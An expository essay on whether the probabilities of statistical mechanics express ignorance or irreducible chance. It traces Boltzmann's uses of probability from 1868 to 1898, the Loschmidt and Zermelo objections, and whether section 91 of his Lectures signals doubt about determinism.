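# Boltzmann's doubts about molecular determinism, and whether the probabilities of statistical mechanics are ignorance or irreducible chance

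## What does it mean to call a probability ignorance or irreducible chance?

Statistical mechanics explains the large-scale behaviour of matter, such as the pressure of a gas or the melting of ice, by combining mechanical laws for the motions of molecules with assumptions about probability. On the standard view, the mechanical laws fix the path of every molecule, and physicists use probability only because nobody can follow so many paths at once. Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906), an Austrian physicist and one of the field's founders, suggested in 1898 that the laws for single molecules might be only approximate formulas for average values. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about what the probabilities stand for, and *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) warns that even the word "probability" has no agreed meaning.

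### A gas as a single point

In the classical picture, a gas is a very large number of small bodies that fly about and hit the walls and each other. A complete description of the gas at one instant, called its microstate, lists the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Each molecule needs six numbers, three for position and three for velocity (physicists usually record momentum, which is mass times velocity). A gas of n molecules therefore needs 6n numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a single point in a space of 6n dimensions, called phase space. Each point in phase space is one possible microstate of the whole gas. As the molecules move, the point traces out a line called the gas's trajectory.

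Nobody measures a microstate, because describing one for a litre of air would take around 10²³ numbers. Laboratories measure large-scale properties such as temperature and pressure instead. Vast numbers of microstates give the same readings. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that look alike at this large scale. Swapping two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the macrostate. In phase space, a macrostate is a region, and some of these regions are enormously larger than others.

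Comparing regions of phase space requires a notion of volume. The natural one is the Liouville measure, which multiplies together the ranges of all the positions and momenta, much as one multiplies length, breadth and height to get the volume of a room. A theorem supports this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains that if every microstate in a region evolves under the usual equations of motion, the region can change shape, even stretching into fine threads that wind all over phase space, but its volume stays the same. So when a physicist assigns probabilities by volume, the probability of a set of histories does not depend on when it is calculated, as it would if the volume changed over time.

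### One hundred molecules

Now take a box that holds just 100 molecules, too sparse to get in each other's way. Each is equally likely to be in the left half or the right half, and where one molecule is has no bearing on where the others are. What is the probability that all 100 are on the left? Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the answer is one half multiplied by itself 100 times:

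(1/2)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

That is about 8 chances in 10³¹. Someone who took a trillion independent snapshots of the box every second would wait about 40 billion years, on average, for one with the right half empty. An even split is far more likely because there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 molecules go left. The probability is 8% for exactly 50 on each side and about 96% for between 40 and 60 on the left.

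We can get the same 2⁻¹⁰⁰ without mentioning probability. Confining one molecule to the left half of the box halves the range of positions open to it and doesn't restrict its velocity. Confining all 100 molecules this way halves the available volume of phase space 100 times, so the microstates with every molecule on the left take up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total volume. Many accounts of statistical mechanics then use a rule called the statistical postulate to turn such shares into probabilities. It says that if a system is in a given macrostate, the probability that its microstate lies in some part of the macrostate's region of phase space is the volume of that part divided by the volume of the whole region. Here the macrostate is "a gas of this energy, somewhere in this box".

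The problem lies in the rule's step from volume to probability. Volume, like length and mass, obeys the mathematical axioms of probability once one scales the total to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that nobody concludes from this that volume *is* probability, because volume does not play the same part in our thinking. We do not, for example, consider a room likely because it is large. Everybody can accept that the all-left region takes up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of phase space, but people dispute what one adds by calling this fraction the *probability* that the gas is there, since the actual gas has one microstate, which is either in the region or outside it.

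### Determinism

The difficulty is greater if the laws of motion are deterministic. Determinism is the claim that the complete, fully definite state at one time and a set of exceptionless laws together logically entail everything that happens afterwards. *Indeterminism, causality and information* (Del Santo, 2021) formulates this in phase space as the claim that each physical state has a unique trajectory. Two trajectories can therefore never cross, since a crossing point would be one state with two futures.

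The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the standard statement of the idea in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and could do the necessary analysis. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Laplace applied this to gases, writing that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

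Determinism is distinct from predictability, although Laplace's wording makes it sound like a claim about prediction and many later writers have taken it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* goes further, stating that for finite beings like us the two have no logical connection at all. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different futures, so a forecaster with slightly imperfect data fails even though the laws allow only one future. The same entry cites work by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery (2007), who showed that a coin tossed under precisely controlled starting conditions, and shielded from outside interference, lands the same way every time. People still give heads a probability of one half, and they are right to, although the way the coin is tossed settles the result before it lands.

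Suppose for now that classical mechanics is deterministic, although determinism seems to fail in some strange cases. Then the microstate of the 100 molecules at noon determines whether they will all be on the left at one o'clock, so the probability given the full state and the laws is 1 or 0. We then need to explain where the probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ comes from.

### Three answers

Laplace thought that probabilities express ignorance. He wrote that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, and he illustrated this with three urns, one containing only black balls and the other two only white. If you don't know which urn is the black one, the probability of drawing a black ball from urn C is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if you learn that urn A is white, and to 1 if you learn that B is white as well. The contents of urn C are the same throughout. Similarly, the probability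 that all 100 molecules of the gas are on the left rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁰ for an observer who learns that ten particular molecules are there, and drops to zero for one who learns that a single molecule is on the right. A probability of this kind is an epistemic probability, which expresses incomplete knowledge of settled facts. Philosophers call a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, a credence. On this account, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is the credence that a reasonable person should have if they know only the macrostate.

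Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, and explained "equally possible" cases as those we are equally undecided about. Critics reply that being equally undecided about some cases just means giving them equal probability, which makes the definition circular. A more physical objection is that a gas released from one half of a box spreads through the whole of it whatever anyone knows about it, so it is odd to explain the spreading with a number that describes an observer's state of mind.

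That complaint leads some people to say that 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is an objective feature of the world, even though the world is deterministic. A "chance" in this sense is a probability that belongs to the world and not to anyone's beliefs. It might be the fraction of the time that the gas spends in the all-left region over a very long run, or how often the result turns up among many similar gases. It might also belong to the simplest and most informative summary of everything that ever happens. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) states the obvious worry that under deterministic laws objective probabilities seem to be either 0 or 1. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), the philosopher David Lewis accepted something like this and thought that objective probability relies on indeterminism. Others have since used Lewis's own theory of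 laws to argue the opposite.

This option is easy to overlook because of how people in the field talk. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) observes that writers on the philosophy of physics often associate "subjective" probability with determinism and "objective" probability with indeterminism. Anyone who adopts this habit will go straight from "the molecules obey deterministic laws" to "the probabilities are only in our heads" without defending the step. The step needs an argument, though there may be one.

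The remaining answer is that the probability is irreducible. Del Santo, quoting the philosopher Phil Dowe, defines a probability as irreducible if further investigation cannot uncover facts "that will provide a better estimate of the probability". The usual example is a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. According to quantum mechanics as most physicists understand it, even the fullest possible description of the atom does not determine when it will decay. An observer's ignorance of the date therefore has a different source from the ignorance Laplace described. *A modal-Hamiltonian interpretation of quantum mechanics* describes ignorance about a deterministic system as contingent and reducible with more information, whereas ignorance about a fundamentally indeterministic system is unavoidable because there is no more information to be had.

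Dowe's wording needs refining because it depends on what investigation can reveal. Suppose a hidden fact about the radium atom fixes when it will decay, but no possible experiment could reveal that fact. Investigation would then never improve the estimate, so the probability would count as irreducible under this wording even if the world were perfectly deterministic. In the stricter and more useful sense, a probability is irreducible if *no further fact about the present state*, discoverable or not, could improve on it.

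The words "present state" also matter, because the same probability can be irreducible before an event and epistemic after it. If a radium atom is kept in a closed box for a year, the probability that it will decay in that time is 0.0004. At the start of the year, this probability is irreducible, if the usual view of quantum mechanics is right. By the end, the atom has either decayed or survived, so for anyone who has not looked inside, 0.0004 is only an epistemic probability. The same distinction applies to the gas. In any classical picture, it is already settled whether all 100 molecules are on the left now, so uncertainty about it is ignorance even if molecules move by chance. Only the probability of where they will be later, such as all on the left in an hour, can be irreducible.

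Each of these answers still has defenders, and some positions fall between them. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) lists several current proposals, including that the probabilities of statistical mechanics come from quantum mechanics, that they represent our knowledge, and that they are "almost objective". The philosopher Wayne Myrvold uses "almost objective" for probabilities that start from human credences but are neither purely subjective nor purely objective.

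### Approximate laws and chancy laws

People often assume that an approximate law must be chancy, a mistake that also causes trouble for readers of Boltzmann. An approximate law gives results that are slightly off, whereas a chancy law gives only probabilities for what happens next, and nothing in the present state would narrow them down.

The schoolbook rule that a falling stone gains speed at a constant rate is only approximate, because gravity weakens with height, by about 0.03% per kilometre near the ground. The correction comes from Newton's law of gravitation, which is also deterministic, so the rule can be approximate without the stone's motion involving chance. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* argues similarly that friction and outside disturbances may make our laws for a billiard ball only approximate, but that this is no reason to give up the idea that the ball follows a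 trajectory.

Knowing that a law gives averages also doesn't tell us whether its probabilities reflect ignorance or irreducible chance. The pressure of a gas on its container is an average over an immense number of impacts, and the formula for it leaves out the tiny fluctuations from one instant to the next. Each impact may still follow from the positions and velocities just before it, since deterministic motion produces plenty of variation to average over.

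A law can also be chancy without being approximate. Even if the yearly decay probability of radium were exactly right, we still couldn't use it to predict when a particular atom will decay. Large numbers can also hide chance. A gram of radium gives off about 37 billion decays a second, and the count varies from one second to the next by only a few parts in a million. Anyone whose measurements couldn't detect that variation would think the rate followed a strict law.

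We therefore can't reliably infer from a law's form whether the processes underlying it are deterministic. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions and move according to a deterministic equation. Given a suitable assumption about the particles' initial distribution, it yields the same statistical predictions as the standard, non-relativistic theory. If Bohm's version is correct, even the radium atom's probability is reducible in the strict sense. So Boltzmann's suggestion that the equations for single molecules are approximate formulas for average values is equally compatible with underlying chance and with a finer deterministic mechanism that nobody has found yet.

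## How did probability enter Boltzmann's gas theory, and what did he mean by it?

Boltzmann had been writing about probability for thirty years when he made his suggestion about single molecules. He needed probability for the second law of thermodynamics, the law that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Entropy is the quantity that rises when heat flows from a hot body to a cold one, or when a gas spreads into an empty space. In his first paper on the subject, in 1866, Boltzmann claimed to derive the second law from mechanics and did not use probability. By the 1890s he held that mechanics alone could never prove the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), he used "probability" in four different technical senses over his career.

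He took the idea from the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had realised that collisions would give the molecules of a gas a whole range of speeds. In 1860 Maxwell asked how common each velocity would be once the gas had settled down, and his answer was

f(v) = A e^(−v²/B)

Here f(v) describes the share of molecules with velocities close to v, B is proportional to the temperature, and A is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Very fast molecules are rare in any gas, but they become more common as the gas gets hotter.

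### A share of the time

In 1868 Boltzmann reworked Maxwell's results, beginning with hard discs moving in a plane. He defined the probability of a range of velocities as the fraction of a very long period that a disc spends in that range. Uffink (2006) shows in *Compendium of the foundations of classical statistical physics* that Boltzmann also treated this probability as the fraction of the discs that have such velocities at one moment.

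The fraction of molecules that are fast at a given moment can differ from the fraction of time that a single molecule is fast. In a gas whose molecules never collide, with 5% of them fast and the rest slow, 5% are fast at any moment, but each molecule is fast either all the time or never. The two fractions agree only if collisions take every molecule through the same speeds in the same proportions, which has to be proved.

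Neither fraction refers to anyone's knowledge. An observer who could follow the molecules would measure them by timing or counting, and Laplace's all-knowing intelligence would get the same values.

Later in the 1868 paper, Boltzmann applied the idea to a whole gas. He defined the probability that the gas is in some region of phase space as the fraction of time that its trajectory spends there. He showed that this fraction is proportional to the region's volume if the trajectory passes through every microstate compatible with the gas's energy. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, who surveyed the field in 1912, named this assumption the ergodic hypothesis. Boltzmann doubted it early on. He wrote in the margin of his own copy of the 1868 paper that it was unproved, and in a paper of 1871 he presented it as a hypothesis. In 1913 two mathematicians showed that no realistic gas can satisfy it exactly,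 though weaker versions survive. The 1871 paper also contains an average over an ensemble, an imagined collection of copies of the gas, but Boltzmann made little use of ensembles until the 1880s.

Uffink infers from an exchange about molecular collisions that Boltzmann was much less willing than Maxwell to derive probabilities from a lack of reasons. In 1867 Maxwell needed to show that collisions turn one pair of velocities into another as often as the reverse. If they didn't, he reasoned, the molecules would have to run through some cycle of velocities more often in one order than in the other, and nobody could give a reason why they should. Boltzmann replied in 1872 that this begs the question, because if molecules did favour one order, that would itself be the reason. The exchange is good evidence of what Boltzmann thought at the time, since he was rejecting an argument whose conclusion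 he wanted.

### A share of the molecules

In 1872 Boltzmann set out to show that a gas will reach Maxwell's distribution from any starting point. He began by explaining that the theory needs probability because molecules are so numerous and quick that we observe only averages, which makes the problems of heat "really problems in probability calculus". This limit on observation explains why physicists are interested in averages, but it plays no part in the definition of f. For most of the paper f is simply the fraction of the molecules with a given velocity, not a measure of our ignorance, as a probability was for Laplace. Boltzmann thought he could probably derive these probabilities from the equations of motion alone.

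To work out how f changes, he had to know how often molecules of different velocities meet. Here he used the collision assumption, which Maxwell had introduced in 1867. The velocities of two molecules that are about to collide are taken to be independent, like the results of two dice. In a gas of N molecules, the number of collisions in a short time between molecules with velocities v₁ and v₂ is then proportional to

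N² f(v₁) f(v₂)

with a further factor for the angle and relative speed of the collision. Boltzmann remarked of this result that "one might almost say it is self-evident", and moved on.

A collision changes the velocities v₁ and v₂ into two new ones, v₁′ and v₂′, and other collisions do the opposite. So the number of molecules with velocity v₁ grows or shrinks according to the difference f(v₁′)f(v₂′) − f(v₁)f(v₂), added up over every possible collision. That is the core of what physicists call the Boltzmann equation. He then defined the quantity

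H = ∫ f(v) ln f(v) d³v

where ln is the natural logarithm and the integral adds up the contributions of all velocities. H is large when the molecules crowd into a few velocities and small when they spread out. Suppose there are only four velocities to choose from. If every molecule has the same one, H is 1 × ln 1 = 0, and if a quarter of them have each, H is 4 × ¼ ln ¼, or about −1.39. Entropy goes the other way, and for N molecules Boltzmann identified it with −kNH, where k is a constant.

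The proof that H never rises, now called the H-theorem, is short. Write a for f(v₁)f(v₂) and b for f(v₁′)f(v₂′). Each kind of collision changes H at a rate proportional to

−(b − a)(ln b − ln a)

Both brackets are positive if b is larger than a and negative if b is smaller, so their product is never negative. Because of the minus sign, H can only fall or stay the same. It stops falling when a equals b for every kind of collision, as happens with Maxwell's distribution.

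Mechanics alone does not explain why a and b are simple products. It determines how two molecules rebound once they meet, but how many pairs with given velocities are about to meet depends on the microstate, and a gas could be in a microstate where fast molecules are mostly heading for other fast ones. The collision assumption is an added premise that rules this out. The proof works only if the assumption also holds at every later moment, although each collision leaves behind two molecules whose velocities are related.

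Boltzmann wrote in 1872 that he had "rigorously proved" that the gas must necessarily approach Maxwell's distribution. Historians disagree about how literally he meant it. Martin Klein found no sign that Boltzmann saw any exceptions, while Jan von Plato thought Boltzmann already knew of them and pointed to a passage about molecules that bounce back and forth along a single line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Klein, because Boltzmann mentions that case only when he extends the result to gases that start out unevenly spread. Badino (2011), in *Mechanistic slumber vs. statistical insomnia*, argues that Boltzmann did not suddenly turn to statistics after his critics objected. Whichever reading is right, the probabilities in the 1872 theorem are counts of molecules.

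### Running the gas backwards

Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's former teacher and lifelong friend, raised the first serious objection in 1876, as an aside in an argument about whether a tall column of gas has the same temperature at the top and the bottom. He imagined a container in which every atom but one lies still on the floor. The moving atom collides with the others, and after a while the gas seems to reach a steady state. If the velocity of every atom were then reversed, the atoms would retrace their paths until one of them had all the energy again and the rest lay on the floor, because the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time.

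Reversing the molecules' velocities does not change H. If H fell while the gas was settling, it must rise by the same amount as the gas retraces its path, so the laws of mechanics cannot imply that H always falls.

In his 1877 reply, Boltzmann called the objection a fallacy but also said it was of the greatest importance. He conceded that nobody could prove the second law from the forces between molecules without assuming something about the initial state. Some initial states do make H rise, he said, but they are extraordinarily improbable, because there are far more uniform arrangements of the molecules than non-uniform ones. He compared this to a lottery, in which 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is exactly as likely as any other set of five numbers, and most draws look jumbled only because most combinations are.

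In 1872 Boltzmann used "probability" to mean the distribution f itself, but in 1877 he described distributions as probable or improbable.

Boltzmann's reply doesn't fully answer Loschmidt, as the earlier example of 100 molecules shows. The microstates with every molecule in the left half of the box take up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the available phase space. Suppose the gas spreads out from there for an hour and all the velocities are then reversed. Neither the motion nor the reversal changes a volume in phase space, so the microstates that are about to return to the left half also take up exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If that fraction is small enough to ignore, we should also ignore the gas that starts in the left half, which anyone can produce with a partition and a pump. Uffink objects that an argument of this kind leaves only gases already in equilibrium, for which the H-theorem is trivial. Darrigol (2021), in *Boltzmann's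 reply to the Loschmidt paradox*, grants that the language is imprecise and that some assumptions are unproved, but finds the essentials of a correct view in the reply. Boltzmann was right about which states are rare, but he hadn't explained why we often find gases in rare states from which they spread out, and never in the equally rare states from which they would gather in one half of the box.

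For nearly twenty years, nobody identified the source of the H-theorem's direction in time. In 1894, after Boltzmann took part in a meeting in Oxford, E. P. Culverwell wrote to *Nature* to ask, "Will anyone say exactly what the H-theorem proves?" Several people replied, all with different answers. S. H. Burbury and G. H. Bryan saw that the direction came from the collision assumption, which treats the velocities of molecules as independent *before* they collide. In Loschmidt's reversed gas, the molecules about to collide are those that had just collided in the original motion. Their velocities are related, so the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. If Boltzmann had instead assumed independence *after* collisions, the same algebra would have shown H rising. Uffink concludes that we cannot choose between the two versions using mechanics and probability theory alone.

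Boltzmann accepted that the H-theorem needed an extra premise. In his *Lectures on Gas Theory*, whose first volume appeared in 1896, he based the theorem on molecular disorder, an assumption closely related to the collision assumption. In *The H-Theorem, Molecular Disorder and Probability*, Parker finds two notions of disorder in the *Lectures* and reads Boltzmann as holding that a gas must be disordered before arguments from probability apply to it. On that reading, disorder is a condition that the gas itself may or may not meet.

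### Seven molecules and seven units of energy

Boltzmann had promised Loschmidt that one could calculate the probabilities of different distributions by counting, and later in 1877 he did it. (He had already used some combinatorics in 1868, as *Statistical Mechanics and Thermodynamics* points out.) His first example was an artificial gas of seven molecules that share seven equal units of energy, with a whole number of units for each molecule. He used the term "complexion" for a full list of how many units each molecule has, which corresponds to a microstate. A state distribution, which corresponds to a macrostate, records only how many molecules have no units, how many have one, and so on.

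Take the distribution 0001123, in which three molecules have no energy, two have one unit each, one has two and one has three. Seven molecules can be put in order in 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways. Swapping the three zeros among themselves makes no difference, and neither does swapping the two ones, so the number of complexions is

P = 7! / (3! × 2!) = 5,040 / 12 = 420

There are 15 possible distributions and 1,716 complexions in all. Dividing P by 1,716 gives what Boltzmann called the probability of the distribution. These are some of his counts, from the English text by Sharp and Matschinsky (2015), *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper*, with the percentages worked out:

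| Distribution | Complexions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1111111 | 1 | 0.06% |
| 0000007 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 0000115 | 105 | 6.1% |
| 0011122 | 210 | 12.2% |
| 0001123 | 420 | 24.5% |

An equal division of the energy is the least probable outcome. The most probable distribution, 0001123, has many molecules with little energy and a few with more. With enormous numbers of molecules, the same calculation yields a smooth curve in which the number of molecules falls by a constant factor with each extra unit of energy. When Boltzmann counted velocities in three dimensions instead of units of energy, the most probable distribution was Maxwell's. He identified it with thermal equilibrium, which he had previously thought of as a state that does not change. He now treated equilibrium as the macrostate with the most microstates, which a gas could occasionally leave.

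The link to entropy is a logarithm. If one copy of the seven-molecule gas has 420 complexions and so does another, the pair has 420 × 420, but the entropy of the pair should be only twice that of one copy. Logarithms turn products into sums, since ln(420 × 420) is twice ln 420. This is the idea in the formula on Boltzmann's tombstone,

S = k log W

where S is the entropy, log is the natural logarithm and W is the number of complexions, or for a real gas the volume of phase space that belongs to the macrostate. Doubling the volume open to 100 molecules multiplies W by 2¹⁰⁰ and so raises the entropy by 100 k ln 2, or about 69 k. Boltzmann never wrote the formula in this form. Max Planck did, and Sharp and Matschinsky complain that he chose a confusing letter, because Boltzmann had used W for the probability (420/1,716 in the example) and not for the count. For a given total the two differ only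 by a constant factor, so the logarithms differ by an added constant.

The number 420 doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The assumption that all 1,716 complexions are equally probable might, because it closely resembles Laplace's rule that cases are equally probable when we are equally undecided between them. Uffink considers whether Boltzmann had this rule in mind and finds no evidence that he accepted it.

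The 1877 paper contains a good reason to think Boltzmann didn't mean ignorance by probability. He tried a different lottery, which seems just as fair, in which the units of energy are handed out one at a time, each to a molecule picked at random. For the small gas, this makes 0011122 the most probable distribution, at 32%, with 0001123 at 21%. A person with no information about the molecules has no obvious reason to prefer either lottery. Boltzmann rejected this one because its most probable distribution does not correspond to thermal equilibrium. He also found that equal steps of energy give the wrong answer for molecules moving in three dimensions, whereas equal steps in each component of velocity give the right one. He was choosing his equally probable cases by their results, which is a sensible way to do physics but doesn't explain why those cases should be equally probable.

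The counting also leaves out how the molecules move. If the seven molecules never interact, a gas that starts as 0000007 will stay that way for ever, however many complexions the other distributions have. Yet, as Uffink observes, the counting strictly applies only to molecules that do not interact, because it treats each molecule's energy as independent of where the others are. Inferring that the gas will move into the more numerous states requires a premise about the dynamics, and Boltzmann didn't give one. The Ehrenfests suggested that he was relying on the ergodic hypothesis without saying so, but he wrote in 1881 that he had not wanted to touch on the question of whether a system passes through all its possible states.

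By 1877, Boltzmann's probabilities no longer followed from the mechanics alone. In 1868 and 1872, anyone who knew how the molecules were moving could have worked out the probabilities. The counting method also requires an assumption about which cases have equal weight, and the motion of a single gas does not determine which do. Uffink sees this as the general direction of the subject, from theories that define probability in mechanical terms to theories that treat it as a conceptually independent ingredient. The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs completed the change in 1902, when he built statistical mechanics on ensembles. Boltzmann himself had gone back to collisions and the H-theorem in the 1890s, considering them a better foundation than counting.

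### A gas that comes back, and a world that began improbably

Ernst Zermelo, then a young assistant of Planck's in Berlin, raised a different objection in 1896. He used a theorem that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had proved in 1890. If a mechanical system is confined to a finite volume of phase space, as a gas in a closed box is, then from almost every starting microstate it will return arbitrarily close to that state again and again.

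The theorem follows because motion preserves volume. If we follow a small region around the starting microstate through equal steps of time, its successive images all have the same volume. The available volume is finite, so two of the images must overlap. If these are the images after 3 and 10 steps, running both back by 3 steps shows that the image after 7 steps overlaps the original region, so some microstates in that region return to it. A little more work extends this to all of them except a set of zero volume.

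H therefore cannot decrease forever. Zermelo concluded that the second law and the mechanical theory of gases could not both be strictly true, and Uffink considers his argument entirely correct.

Boltzmann answered that they need not both be strictly true, because the second law is a statement of probability and the exceptions are too rare to matter. Assuming a billion molecules, he estimated that a cubic centimetre of air would take about 10 to the power of 10⁹ seconds, a number with a billion digits, to return to an earlier state. With the modern figure of about 10¹⁹ molecules, the time is even longer. Zermelo pointed out that Boltzmann had assumed the gas would go through all its other states first. In small systems, though, returns are common. If the seven-molecule gas moved at random among its complexions, one molecule would have all the energy about once in every 245 steps.

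Boltzmann expected a graph of H over time to stay close to its minimum almost always and to rise now and then to a peak, with high peaks far rarer than low ones. He drew this curve in his second reply to Zermelo in 1897 and discussed it again in a paper that Shim (2025) translated in *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"*. He never proved that the curve of a real gas looks like this. Mathematicians have since derived the Boltzmann equation from mechanics only under restrictive conditions.

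The curve has no preferred direction in time. If H is well above its minimum at some moment, that moment is most probably near the top of a peak, so H was probably lower a little earlier and will probably be lower a little later. Applied to a glass of half-melted ice, this means that the ice will probably be more melted in ten minutes, which is right, but also that it was probably more melted ten minutes ago, which is absurd. Zermelo made essentially this objection. He wrote that probability theory is neutral between past and future, so Boltzmann still had to give a physical explanation of why we only ever see H decrease.

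In his second reply, Boltzmann assumed that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, began in a very improbable state and is still in one. He admitted that nobody could prove this. Philosophers now call this kind of assumption the past hypothesis. In the second volume of the *Lectures*, in 1898, he wrote that the one-sidedness of the H-theorem lies "uniquely and solely in the initial conditions". This assumption repairs his reply to Loschmidt, at least in outline. A gas confined to half a box and a gas whose molecules are all set to rush back there are equally rare in phase space, but a world that started far from equilibrium keeps providing the means to make the first and not the second. The assumption is about how the universe began, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

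### A statistical law for determined molecules

None of this requires the molecules to move by chance. For example, 100 molecules could start in the left half of the box, pass freely through each other, and bounce between the walls, each at its own constant speed. Their starting positions and velocities determine where each one will be at any later time. Because their speeds differ, the molecules get out of step, and before long roughly half are on the right. If you reversed all the velocities after an hour, the molecules would all be back on the left an hour later.

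This gas will still very probably spread. Of all the velocities the molecules could have had at the start, about 96%, measured by volume in phase space, lead to between 40 and 60 molecules on the left an hour later. A few lead to a more uneven split, and an extremely small share lead to all 100 being on the left. A particular gas's starting microstate and the laws of motion determine which of these happens. Boltzmann could therefore call the second law a theorem of probability, as he did in *Nature* in 1895, while believing that every molecule in the gas had only one possible future.

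## Did Boltzmann doubt that molecular motion is determined?

In section 91 of the second volume of the *Lectures on Gas Theory* (1898), Boltzmann mentions the possibility that the basic equations for the motion of individual molecules are "only approximate formulas which give average values". He explained that the averages would come from a great many fast-moving entities in a medium surrounding the molecules. Some later writers have read this passage as an early rejection of determinism, although Boltzmann didn't say whether things at this deeper level happen by chance.

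### A medium behind the molecules

Boltzmann introduced the idea casually, writing that since it was popular to look forward to a time when "our view of nature will have been completely changed", he would mention a possibility of his own. The historian S. G. Brush cites the remark about changing views as an example of the dissatisfaction with the foundations of physics that was common among German and French scientists at the time. Boltzmann did not develop the suggestion into a theory. He compared the molecular equations to the laws of meteorology, which hold only for averages over long series of observations, and added that the hidden entities would have to be numerous and quick enough to produce the right averages within millionths of a second.

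Why would so many entities be needed? Suppose a molecule receives N separate pushes in some short time. The pushes have an average strength m, and they typically differ from it by an amount s. If they are independent of each other, the total push is N × m on average, but its typical deviation from that is only √N × s, because strong and weak pushes largely cancel. The relative scatter is therefore

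(√N × s) / (N × m) = (s/m) / √N

If s is about as large as m, the scatter is 10% for a hundred pushes, 1% for ten thousand, and about one part in a million for a trillion. A physicist who can't measure that finely will take the average for an exact law. These figures hold for independent pushes. If the trillion pushes came in bursts of a million identical ones, there would be only a million independent events, and the scatter would be one part in a thousand.

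Suppose, for illustration, that a gas molecule receives a trillion pushes every millionth of a second. In ordinary air, a molecule travels for about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds between collisions with other molecules. In that time it would receive about 150 million pushes, with a scatter of just under one part in ten thousand. The usual equations would describe its flight very well, though not perfectly.

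This arithmetic doesn't depend on why one push is stronger than another. The entities might be tiny elastic balls that follow Newton's laws exactly, so a complete description of the balls and the molecules would allow only one future. Or each entity might change direction at random, with nothing in the present state determining when. If the pushes are equally varied and equally independent in the two cases, the molecule will have the same average motion and the same scatter, so what Boltzmann wrote in section 91 is compatible with both.

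Boltzmann was, however, giving up the idea that the positions and velocities of the molecules are enough to determine what they do next, because on his suggestion the medium would also affect their motion. Determinism could still be true, because it concerns the complete state of the world, which would include the medium.

Boltzmann meant the averages to follow from the probability calculus, but this doesn't show that he doubted molecular motion is determined, because he had long applied that calculus to molecules whose paths he took to be fixed. The comparison with meteorology doesn't suggest chance either, since a table of average July temperatures is compatible with every movement of the air having a cause.

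The medium was also a less exotic idea in 1898 than it may sound now, because most physicists believed that an invisible substance, the ether, filled space and carried light. According to *Molecular Chaos and Determinism*, Culverwell had suggested in 1890 that the one-way behaviour of gases might arise at the level of molecules, perhaps through interactions with the ether. Boltzmann himself discussed in 1895 how colliding molecules might set off electric vibrations in the ether around them. He conceded that someone might call his account a series of imperfectly proved hypotheses, but he was content to have shown that an explanation wasn't impossible.

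A lecture Boltzmann gave the year after section 91 appeared offers a hint of how he pictured such a medium. Heinrich Hertz, the discoverer of radio waves, had proposed a version of mechanics without forces, in which bodies influence each other only through fixed connections between their positions. Boltzmann thought it conceivable that physicists would one day explain all action through media whose particles obeyed Hertz's scheme, and would therefore follow strict mechanical rules. He was not discussing gases there, so this is only weak evidence about section 91, but it shows that a deeper medium did not suggest chance to him.

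Boltzmann also says in Section 91 that the use of the probability calculus in gas theory cannot be rigorously deduced from the equations of motion. This is the gap that his counting method left open in 1877, when he had to assume which cases have equal weight. Someone who is certain that every molecule has only one possible future can agree with him about this, and most people who work on the subject do, so the statement is not a doubt about determinism.

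### Did the doubt begin in 1895?

Del Santo (2019), in *Striving for Realism, not for Determinism*, calls Boltzmann the first modern physicist to challenge determinism. The paper dates the challenge to 1895, citing a 1973 encyclopedia article by the historian of physics Max Jammer. Del Santo repeats the date in the 2021 essay on indeterminism and causality, quoting as evidence the sentence from section 91 and attributing it to the 1896 volume of the *Lectures*. But section 91 is in the second volume, from 1898, so the sentence can't show what Boltzmann thought in 1895.

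The obvious place to look for an earlier doubt is his letter to *Nature*, *On certain Questions of the Theory of Gases*, in which he replied to Culverwell and others about the H-theorem. Boltzmann gives its date as 28 February 1895 in a note in the paper that Shim translated. He refers to probability throughout the letter, and at one point writes that "haphazard governs freely". Out of context, this could be mistaken for a claim that molecules move by chance.

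In context, "haphazard" refers to how the gas starts out. Boltzmann claims that H will probably decrease if nobody has specially arranged the initial state for some purpose and haphazard governs instead. He uses the word once more, when he imagines choosing a point "guided by haphazard" on the curve of H over time, which means picking a random moment in the gas's history. In both passages, haphazard has no effect on what a molecule does once it is moving.

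The letter also contains an argument that would fail if molecules moved by chance. Boltzmann considers a vessel with oxygen in one half and nitrogen in the other. The gases mix for a while, and then somebody reverses every velocity. He accepts that they will separate again, because the reversed system moves "exactly in the opposite way". If the outcomes of collisions were a matter of chance, this would be almost impossible, because each of an enormous number of collisions would have to happen to undo an earlier one. Boltzmann could have answered Culverwell quickly by denying that the gas would retrace its path, but he granted that it would and argued that such cases are extremely improbable.

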